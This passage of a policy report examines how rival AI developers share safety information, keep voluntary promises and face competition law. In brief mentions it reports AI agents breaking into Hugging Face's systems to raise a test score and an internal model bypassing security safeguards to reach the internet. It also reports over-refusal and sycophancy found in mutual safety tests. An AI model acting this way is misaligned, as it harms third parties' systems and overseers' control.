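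Musk's case is weak evidence that litigation has stopped safety cooperation, because it concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, not anything the companies' safety teams had told each other. But it shows that a dispute between founders can last for years and continue after a verdict, so companies cannot simply wait for it to end before setting up an exchange of safety information.

Companies can also use a rival's failures in their publicity, but they don't always do so. In summer 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned against dismissing the breach as one company's failure, rather than presenting it as proof that Anthropic was safer. He acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic and urged every frontier developer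 to act as if the breach had been its own. He still used the incident to support his own policy, but a company has less to fear from disclosing its next failure when its rivals respond this way.

### Keeping a rival out

GIFCT, the industry's counter-terrorism body, had a dispute about X, one of its founders. In August 2024 the Sunday Times reported that members believed X's place on the board was damaging the group's credibility. According to BusinessWorld's *Anti-terror tech group worried Musk's X membership threatens its credibility*, which carried a Reuters summary of the story, researchers at the Community Security Trust, a British charity that combats antisemitism, found propaganda videos from Hamas, Hezbollah and Palestinian Islamic Jihad on X within ten minutes. The newspaper also said Musk had dismissed much of X's moderation team, let banned extremists return, and failed to make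 X's full financial contribution to GIFCT. It described these changes as part of his plan to make X a "free speech" platform. Neither X nor GIFCT immediately responded to requests for comment.

These complaints were about more than Musk's personality. A founder that uses a joint body's services without paying its full share is free-riding, and the other members may reasonably object. Their concern about credibility was also practical, because governments and smaller platforms may trust GIFCT less if a company with weak moderation helps to direct it.

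X later left the board. Its departure alone does not show whether the other members pushed it out, Musk lost interest, or the money was decisive. GIFCT continued to operate and had 39 member companies by November 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Member Forum* (2025). The following month, GIFCT (2025) announced that Discord and Twitch had been elected to its board for 2026.

For an industry body, losing a company's data matters more than losing the company from its board. If terrorist videos are easiest to find on X, then X is one of the platforms that most needs other companies' hashes, and hashes of the videos it finds could help them. The body can take away a company's vote and still exchange hashes with it. If the only penalty is expulsion, members have to choose between tolerating poor conduct and making the videos harder to remove.

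TikTok, by contrast, reportedly wanted to join GIFCT but could not. According to The Final Boss, an anonymous newsletter, GIFCT rejected TikTok's application and denied it access to the group's database, although TikTok had completed the required training and addressed concerns about its links to China. Tech Against Terrorism (2022), an organisation that helps platforms counter terrorist use of their services, confirmed part of this account when it announced in September 2022 that TikTok had signed its pledge and gone through its mentorship programme, which GIFCT has used to prepare applicants.

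The newsletter names Meta, Microsoft, YouTube and X as GIFCT's leaders at the time. Meta and YouTube compete directly with TikTok for short-video viewers, so they had a commercial motive to deny it the reputational benefit of membership. But worries about giving a Chinese-owned company access to sensitive data could have led to the same decision. It is impossible to tell from an anonymous account which mattered more.

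According to GIFCT's *Who We Are*, its board in 2024 consisted of the founding companies, at least one rotating member company, any new companies that met its leadership criteria, and the non-voting chair of its independent advisory committee. Because direct competitors dominated the board, an applicant it rejected could always suspect a commercial reason, even if the board had acted fairly.

SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now known, is the most obvious frontier AI company missing from the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, the company he sued. Its absence alone does not show that the lawsuit is the reason, or whether SpaceXAI declined to join, failed to meet the Forum's conditions or expected a refusal. A regulator could ask SpaceXAI and the Forum whether the company ever applied. It could also ask whether members would still warn SpaceXAI about a dangerous weakness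 in its models, which matters more to the public than its membership.

### Suspicion of safety proposals

When Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September 2026, some competitors and officials suspected a commercial motive. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, accused the largest developers of using fear to win exemptions from competition rules and called their plan "a cartel by another name". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the rules could keep newcomers out. Yildirim (2026) reported both reactions in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*.

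Gomez has a commercial interest too, because Cohere sells AI models and would have to meet standards that larger rivals had written. He may still be right, because a large developer can spread the cost of an elaborate test over far more customers than a small one can. A rule can therefore both improve safety and protect the leading companies.

Suspicion of a company's motives obstructs cooperation when nothing the company does can dispel it. If people treat an offer to slow down as an attempt to form a cartel, and a refusal as proof of recklessness, a company gains little from making the offer. Officials can judge a proposal better by examining its terms than by guessing at the motives behind it. For example, a licence that every developer must buy protects leading companies from newcomers more than a testing rule that applies only to models above a stated level of capability and costs each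 company in proportion to its size.

A proposal also arouses less suspicion when the proposer gives something up. Writing an essay takes very little sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic later decided to delay training its next model, which is a larger sacrifice because its rivals can exploit the lost time. Some suspicion remains, since a company could make such a sacrifice for the sake of its reputation.

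Public rivalry over safety can sometimes do good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is a chief executive's favourable account of his own strategy, but it is plausible because developers compete hard for researchers. A company can copy a practice it has heard about without trusting the rival that started it, but it cannot learn from a jailbreak or an incident that the rival keeps secret.

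### Cooperation between open rivals

On 1 August 2025, news broke that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice, and said it was disappointed because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. On 27 August, the two companies published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models.

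Anthropic and OpenAI had carried out the tests in early summer, before the dispute, but both still published the results while the dispute was recent. Anthropic had also said that it would continue to give OpenAI access for safety evaluations and for comparing performance. It therefore treated its rival's safety researchers differently from its rival's product developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on models the other had already released, and each relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models for the tests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting request, but were easier to jailbreak than its own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which reduced their errors but also made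 them less useful.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated situations. It found that o3 behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with simulated misuse, including requests related to drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it tended to agree with users when it should not have.

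Both companies published findings that favoured a competitor in some respects. They released their reports at the same time, so neither had to publish first and hope that the other would follow. The exchange carried relatively little commercial risk because it covered models already on sale and did not require either company to reveal its training methods. It shows that open rivals can cooperate on tests of released models, but it is weaker evidence that they would share results on unreleased ones.

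In July 2026, cooperation spread among employees when more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some signatories were senior executives. After the Hugging Face breach, Altman also said that developers might have to pace their work, and that the breach had led OpenAI to pause its own training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

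The signatures show that many employees of rival companies want the same thing. But signing a public statement doesn't reveal any secrets, and an employee who supports cooperation may still need permission to share a test result with a rival company.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed that every frontier developer give independent evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to do so regardless of what others did. The paper also called for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of unchecked progress, and for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The evaluators would check whether each company was keeping its commitments, so a company could rely on their findings even if it distrusted its rival's chief executive.

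Altman and Musk quickly embraced the essay, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Musk had lost his case against OpenAI only four months earlier. Their agreement shows that people in a bitter legal dispute can publicly support the same safety measure, but their support didn't commit either of them to anything.

Three days after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* also reported that discussions about a standards body had begun before the essay, so the essay drew more attention to the subject but did not start the talks. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*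 (2026) reported that the talks followed a proposal by Hassabis for an organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

The main joint result reported so far is a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to open it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* reported that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that the companies had not said what powers it would have to enforce them.

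According to 李's fuller summary of the report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself or how it would divide that work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The group did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, but might do so if their models became capable enough. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create such organisations in response to public concern.

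The plan covers common standards and tests, not coordinated delay. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's second essay, but it had promised to do that unilaterally. The talks show that public quarrels need not prevent rivals from designing a joint body. Accepting an unwelcome finding from that body would be harder, and the companies have not yet had to do so.

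The plan also faced obstacles beyond the quarrels between its founders. The companies had first wanted federal oversight. According to 李, the White House drafted an order to create a joint public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

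### What an official can do

Officials have little power over what chief executives say about one another, but they can help make cooperation less dependent on those executives. Each company can authorise named safety and security staff to share agreed kinds of information, such as jailbreaks and warnings of ongoing attacks, without asking the chief executive each time. It should also name deputies, because people change jobs. An official can test the arrangement by asking a company's security team to contact its counterpart at a rival that evening. If the team first needs approval from the chief executive's office, the next dispute between the companies' leaders could stop them sharing information.

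Companies can also protect these channels in their commercial contracts. Anthropic's decision to keep safety testing open while it cut OpenAI's other access is a useful precedent. A developer's terms of service could guarantee that a rival's safety researchers keep their access even if the developer suspends the rest of the rival company for copying its product. The researchers would need separate accounts, so that the developer could check that nobody was using those accounts for commercial work.

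A neutral convener can help when companies don't trust one another enough to negotiate directly. The convener should have no competing product, control the agenda, and decide on membership applications under published criteria. If GIFCT had an independent panel that gave TikTok written reasons for any refusal, TikTok could respond to them, and outsiders could judge whether they concerned security or competition. The convener also needs income that no single member can cut off, such as fees that companies pay a year in advance.

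A government can appoint the convener or do the job itself, but political leaders may be no more willing to support cooperation than company leaders. Two days after Amodei's first essay appeared, President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax", Claims Journal reported. An official who expects political support to shift can back an independent convener with a fixed term and funding already in place.

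Companies should settle the terms of an information exchange while relations are good. They can agree not to use shared material in advertising, and to use it in lawsuits only when a court requires it. A court could still order disclosure, which is another reason to keep shared reports short and factual. The terms should also cover what happens when a member stops paying, weakens its safety work or sues another member. That member might lose its vote but still send and receive urgent warnings.

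A company should also have to give notice, perhaps 90 days, before it stops sharing. Its rivals could then rely on it through the first weeks of a quarrel, and its leaders would have time to reconsider.

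## Checking what voluntary promises have delivered

Companies that agree to share safety information rely on each other's promises, and a government that leaves safety to the industry relies on them too. In the assurance game, a believable promise from one company can make the other confident enough to start sharing. But if the promise isn't kept, the other company may give up an advantage and get nothing in return.

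### Four questions to ask about a promise

A promise is specific if two people who know all the facts would be able to agree on whether the company kept it. "We will not start training this model before January" meets this test, but "We will invest in security" does not, because almost any spending would satisfy it.

Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document, but they can't check how well it guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, unless the company gives them access. Verifying a promise about internal conduct therefore requires a named outsider with access and permission to report what they find.

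An official should check whether a promise lapses if a rival defects. Such a condition can be reasonable, because a company in an assurance game has good reason not to promise to share regardless of what others do. If there is one, the official should find out what triggers it, who decides that it has been triggered, how far the company may then lower its safeguards, and whether the company has to tell anyone.

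In the two-company game without the bonus, a company gains 2 by withholding, so a promise to share changes its decision only if the penalty for breaking the promise is greater than 2. That penalty might be a fine, a lost contract or the departure of valued staff. It is close to nothing if managers can rewrite the promise whenever it becomes inconvenient.

A company may also keep a promise that made no difference, because it already planned to do what it promised. Comparing its conduct before and after the promise, and with the conduct of companies that made no promise, helps show whether the promise changed anything.

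### Scores for the promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary AI commitments to the White House. Others joined later, bringing the total to 16. In February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. In May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.

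| Promise | Specific? | Can outsiders verify it? | Lapses if a rival defects? | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Partly; many of the undertakings are broad | Only where companies publish evidence | No stated condition | Mainly bad publicity |
| Elections accord | Barely; it sets no measures of success | Only where companies publish evidence | No stated condition | Mainly bad publicity |
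| Seoul commitments | Companies had a deadline for publishing a safety framework, but chose most of its content | Publication, yes; conduct, mostly no | No stated condition | Mainly bad publicity |

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed marking scheme based on the eight White House commitments. The average score was just over half the available marks, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

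A company could score zero because its security was poor or because it had said nothing about its security. The study therefore measures how far companies showed that they had kept their promises, rather than whether they kept them. The difference hardly matters to a rival deciding whether to rely on the promise, because in both cases the rival has no evidence that the company kept it.

The Seoul commitments led companies to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed those of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from companies not adopting practices that a competitor already had.

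Most of the frameworks also failed to specify the capabilities at which the company would pause development. The signatories had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds, but nobody can tell when that promise applies without a clear threshold.

Compliance with the elections accord is harder to judge, partly because the accord set no targets. Its signatories promised, among other things, to develop ways to identify AI-generated content and to look for deceptive material on their services. When the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), it had to rely largely on what the companies disclosed. Even if little deceptive content had spread in 2024, that would not have shown that the accord prevented it.

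Broader ratings cover what companies do as well as what they promise. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, had an independent panel grade eight companies for its winter 2025 AI Safety Index. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+.

In 2026 Anthropic also began to grade itself against published goals. In February it promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bug bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was better than most of the promises in the table because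 it was specific and had a deadline, but Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became able to help make dangerous weapons, the company had to have stricter safeguards ready. The company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

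On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment, giving several reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). It had struggled to tell when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

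The company gives more weight to competition in the policy itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

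The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two differ widely for AI that can greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, detailed records of its AI development, tests of how its models behave, and reports with outside review. These steps are useful, but a company could take them all and still be unable to make that argument. The gap already matters because, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic said in autumn 2026 that it had reached its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its research.

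Other developers had adopted similar conditions earlier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 is vaguer. The company said its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

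OpenAI's promise holds until a rival defects. Anthropic has also made what it calls competitor-contingent commitments, under which it aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition protects a company from being the only one to hold back, but if every developer waited for the others, none would start. A regulator could solve this problem by collecting identical promises that take effect on the same day, once every named company has signed, and appointing someone to check compliance.

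### Honest realism or an escape clause

Defenders of these conditions think a company should not promise what it would be unwise to do. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of Anthropic's change posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. In this view, the old policy only looked binding, and the new one describes more accurately what the company would do under pressure. Anthropic also says it could have kept the old structure by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, which would have been less honest.

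Critics can reply that a company under pressure will nearly always find a rival to blame. OpenAI would judge for itself whether another developer's safeguards were comparable to its own, and Anthropic would judge whether it was confident in its rivals. If each company uses the others to justify lower standards, all of them can lower their standards without any having moved first. The timing of Anthropic's change also invites suspicion, because the company removed its promise before it had been tested. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused while reckless ones carried on, had not yet arisen.

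Anthropic's reasons justify refusing to promise an indefinite pause. They explain less well why it didn't leave a smaller promise in place, such as to stop for up to two months if a named safeguard was not ready. A leading developer would be unlikely to lose its ability to do safety research during a pause of that length, and rivals could still rely on the promise.

An official can distinguish the two readings by how a company uses its condition. A company acting in good faith would name the rival and the missing safeguard, lower its own standards no further than necessary, and restore them once the rival improved. It would also support rules that bound everyone, because they would remove its stated reason for holding back. Anthropic has asked for such rules, but its record is disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that a leaked bill drafted by the company was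 not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. In November, Amodei argued that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress. The company wants the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. Amodei said the decision was prompted by a wish "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", not by an incident (Ortutay,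 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

Constantin also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better software for detecting misuse, which delayed some launches. According to Constantin, the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved. Constantin added that whenever Anthropic finishes training a model more advanced than any before it, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make later models more capable.

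The delay does fairly well on the four questions. It has a minimum length, and Anthropic did not make it conditional on what rivals do. But the test for ending it is vague, because only Anthropic decides whether it has been met. Outsiders can't easily see when a training run begins, though evaluators working inside the company could confirm it. Breaking the promise would embarrass Amodei, but there is no set penalty.

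The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the group's model probably understates the effect slightly. Yet six weeks is nearly half the lead of a developer that is three months ahead, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

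The estimate is so low largely because Anthropic is not stopping its research. Its staff can keep looking for better training methods while the large training run waits, so much of the lost time may be recovered later. The delay can still be a real sacrifice, since customers may get the next model weeks late and the company may lose sales, even if the more dangerous models that follow arrive almost on schedule.

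The delay could also reduce risk without slowing development much. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights harder to steal, the next model will be safer whenever it is released. An official judging the delay should ask in January what the company fixed and whether it would otherwise have started training in November.

The 14-day wait may slow progress more than the training delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place throughout a period of rapid automation, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep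 using the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic adopted. The game predicts such a gap, because a law would make rivals wait too. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic's offer to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour.

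Anthropic's competitors have given no clear sign of following. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model. OpenAI's Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day as Amodei's, proposing shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported no matching delay. OpenAI had, however, postponed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to gain unauthorised internet access. Both companies have therefore slowed down within three months, OpenAI after an incident and Anthropic without one, but neither made its delay conditional on the other's, and neither can count on the other to delay again.

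### The charge that Anthropic is not a safe company

Twelve days before Anthropic announced the delay, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a signed statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. It also says Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its safety pledges and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's announcement cited the February decision as an example.

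Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that the statement appeared the day before Anthropic's shares began trading and had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories included the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, along with safety researchers and people who want AI to advance as fast as possible. A few had a commercial interest, such as Igor Babuschkin, who runs another AI company. Given this range of opinion, one rival's interest is unlikely to explain the statement. But people who disagree about whether AI should speed up or slow down can hardly agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

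Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation, so the word "quietly" is unfair to the February decision. The charge that Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause is accurate, and the company does not deny removing the pledge.

In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson answered critics in general terms, saying that the company had sought to make AI companies compete on safety and remained true to that vision. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei addressed the central charge more directly. He denied that this "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also acknowledged a tension, because leading gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but speeds up the whole field.

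Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a poor trade-off, because Anthropic's example encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. He adds that Amodei himself says a company in second place can still set an example. The two disagree about whether the practices that spread are good enough to outweigh the added speed. Amodei believes careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If he is right, competitors who match them will not make AI safe.

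Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Stopping would go further than a six-week delay, but the promise is much weaker because only the company knows what it believes, and it has not said what evidence would change its mind.

Going back on a promise also appears to have done Anthropic little harm. It lost some allies in the safety movement, but nine months after dropping its commitment to pause, it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Investors did not seem to mind restraint either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited Reuters in noting that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives regulators some reason to doubt a chief executive who says shareholders would never tolerate a delay.

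### When goodwill has made a difference

Voluntary promises have achieved the most when other companies could see and copy the result without losing ground. Within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. GovAI describes such frameworks as a foundation for later AI laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic, which is not a neutral judge, counted this among its successes, but the order of events supports the claim. The promise to write a framework has lasted better than the promise to pause, partly because governments made frameworks a legal duty before companies had a reason to abandon them.

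Voluntary commitments have also produced safeguards that one company could afford on its own. Anthropic says its original policy led it to develop better software to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it considered a reasonable cost, and some other companies have since added similar software for biological weapons. The commitment seems to have changed the company's behavior, because staff had to finish the safeguards before launching the models that needed them.

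Promises have achieved much less where the work is expensive and hidden, as with the security of model weights, or where how much a company loses by keeping its promise depends on how fast rivals are moving. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* said each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The delays at OpenAI and Anthropic show that leaders can resist that pressure for a while if they choose to, but nobody had the power to require either delay if the leaders had been unwilling.

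Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving that choice to chief executives at all and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It says in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough.

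Until such a body exists, an official can still get more out of a promise by negotiating its terms. If a company offers to slow down "if necessary", the official can ask it to specify which test result would make slowing down necessary, which evaluator would see that result, and the minimum delay that would follow. If the company wants its promise to depend on what rivals do, the same evaluator can decide whether that condition has been met. The company should also give public notice before it weakens the promise, as it would before leaving an information exchange. If a company refuses all of these terms, officials can place little reliance on its promise.

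## Judging whether competition law is a real barrier

Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) limits the agreements rival companies can make. An AI developer can delay its own model for as long as it likes, but if it promises a rival to delay for as long as the rival does too, the two may have made an illegal agreement. Such a condition makes a promise more useful to other companies but also legally riskier.

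Companies often cite competition law as a reason for not cooperating more. To judge this claim, an official needs to know roughly how a court would treat the specific kind of cooperation, because the legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Sharing a jailbreak with a rival, for example, carries far less legal risk than agreeing on a release date.

### How a US court would decide

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, so a court first asks whether the companies agreed on anything. It can infer an agreement from their messages and behaviour, but companies that make similar decisions independently do not break this law. The recent training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, look like separate decisions.

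If a court finds that the companies did agree, it then decides which legal test to apply. Under the per se rule, some agreements between competitors, including those to fix prices or limit output, are illegal whatever their motive or effect, and executives can go to prison in serious cases. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court explained that the rule exists "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The court made an exception in that case because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams cooperate. AI developers would struggle to claim the same exception, since each can build a model alone.

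Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The person suing first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition, and most cases fail at this step. If they succeed, the companies can point to a benefit for competition, such as a better product, and the person suing can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it.

An antitrust lawsuit against two members of the Frontier Model Forum for exchanging details of a jailbreak would probably fail. The companies have an agreement, but it doesn't affect what they charge or when they release a model, and customers lose nothing when both models resist the same attack. The same reasoning applies to sharing hashes of abuse images. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that antitrust law should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing",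 according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Their statement did not cover AI models, but a jailbreak resembles the technical information they had in mind.

Sharing test results on unreleased models is riskier under competition law. If the results revealed a developer's progress or launch date, a rival might compete less hard, which could harm customers. Companies can reduce this risk by sending results to an independent body that tells other companies about the danger and the safeguard but leaves out dates and scores.

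Common standards are usually lawful, but companies have misused them. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that antitrust law applied to the manufacturers' conduct. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face a similar complaint if its tests suited the three founders' models and customers began to demand its certificate.

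A standard should also leave companies free to do better than it requires. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using an agreement to share pollution-control technology to avoid competing over it, and the carmakers settled the case. AI developers that agreed on a minimum set of safety tests would be in a much stronger legal position than developers that agreed not to do more than the minimum.

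### Why public safety is a weak defence

An agreement between developers to delay releases is the form of cooperation most open to challenge under competition law, because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the developers might not be allowed to use their best argument, that the delay prevents a disaster.

The obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, which stopped clients from comparing prices. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In its view, Congress had already decided that competition serves the public, and a profession that disagreed should ask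 Congress to change the law.

Under this ruling, companies can defend an agreement by showing that it helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. A common safety test can meet that standard because it helps customers compare models, but an agreement to delay releases is harder to defend because it mostly leaves customers with fewer models to choose from.

Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by test results, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* published anonymous answers from competition experts to questions about coordinated slowdowns. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation. Another said the 1978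 ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. The dispute matters a great deal for a coordinated delay but hardly at all for an exchange of jailbreaks, which does little harm to competition.

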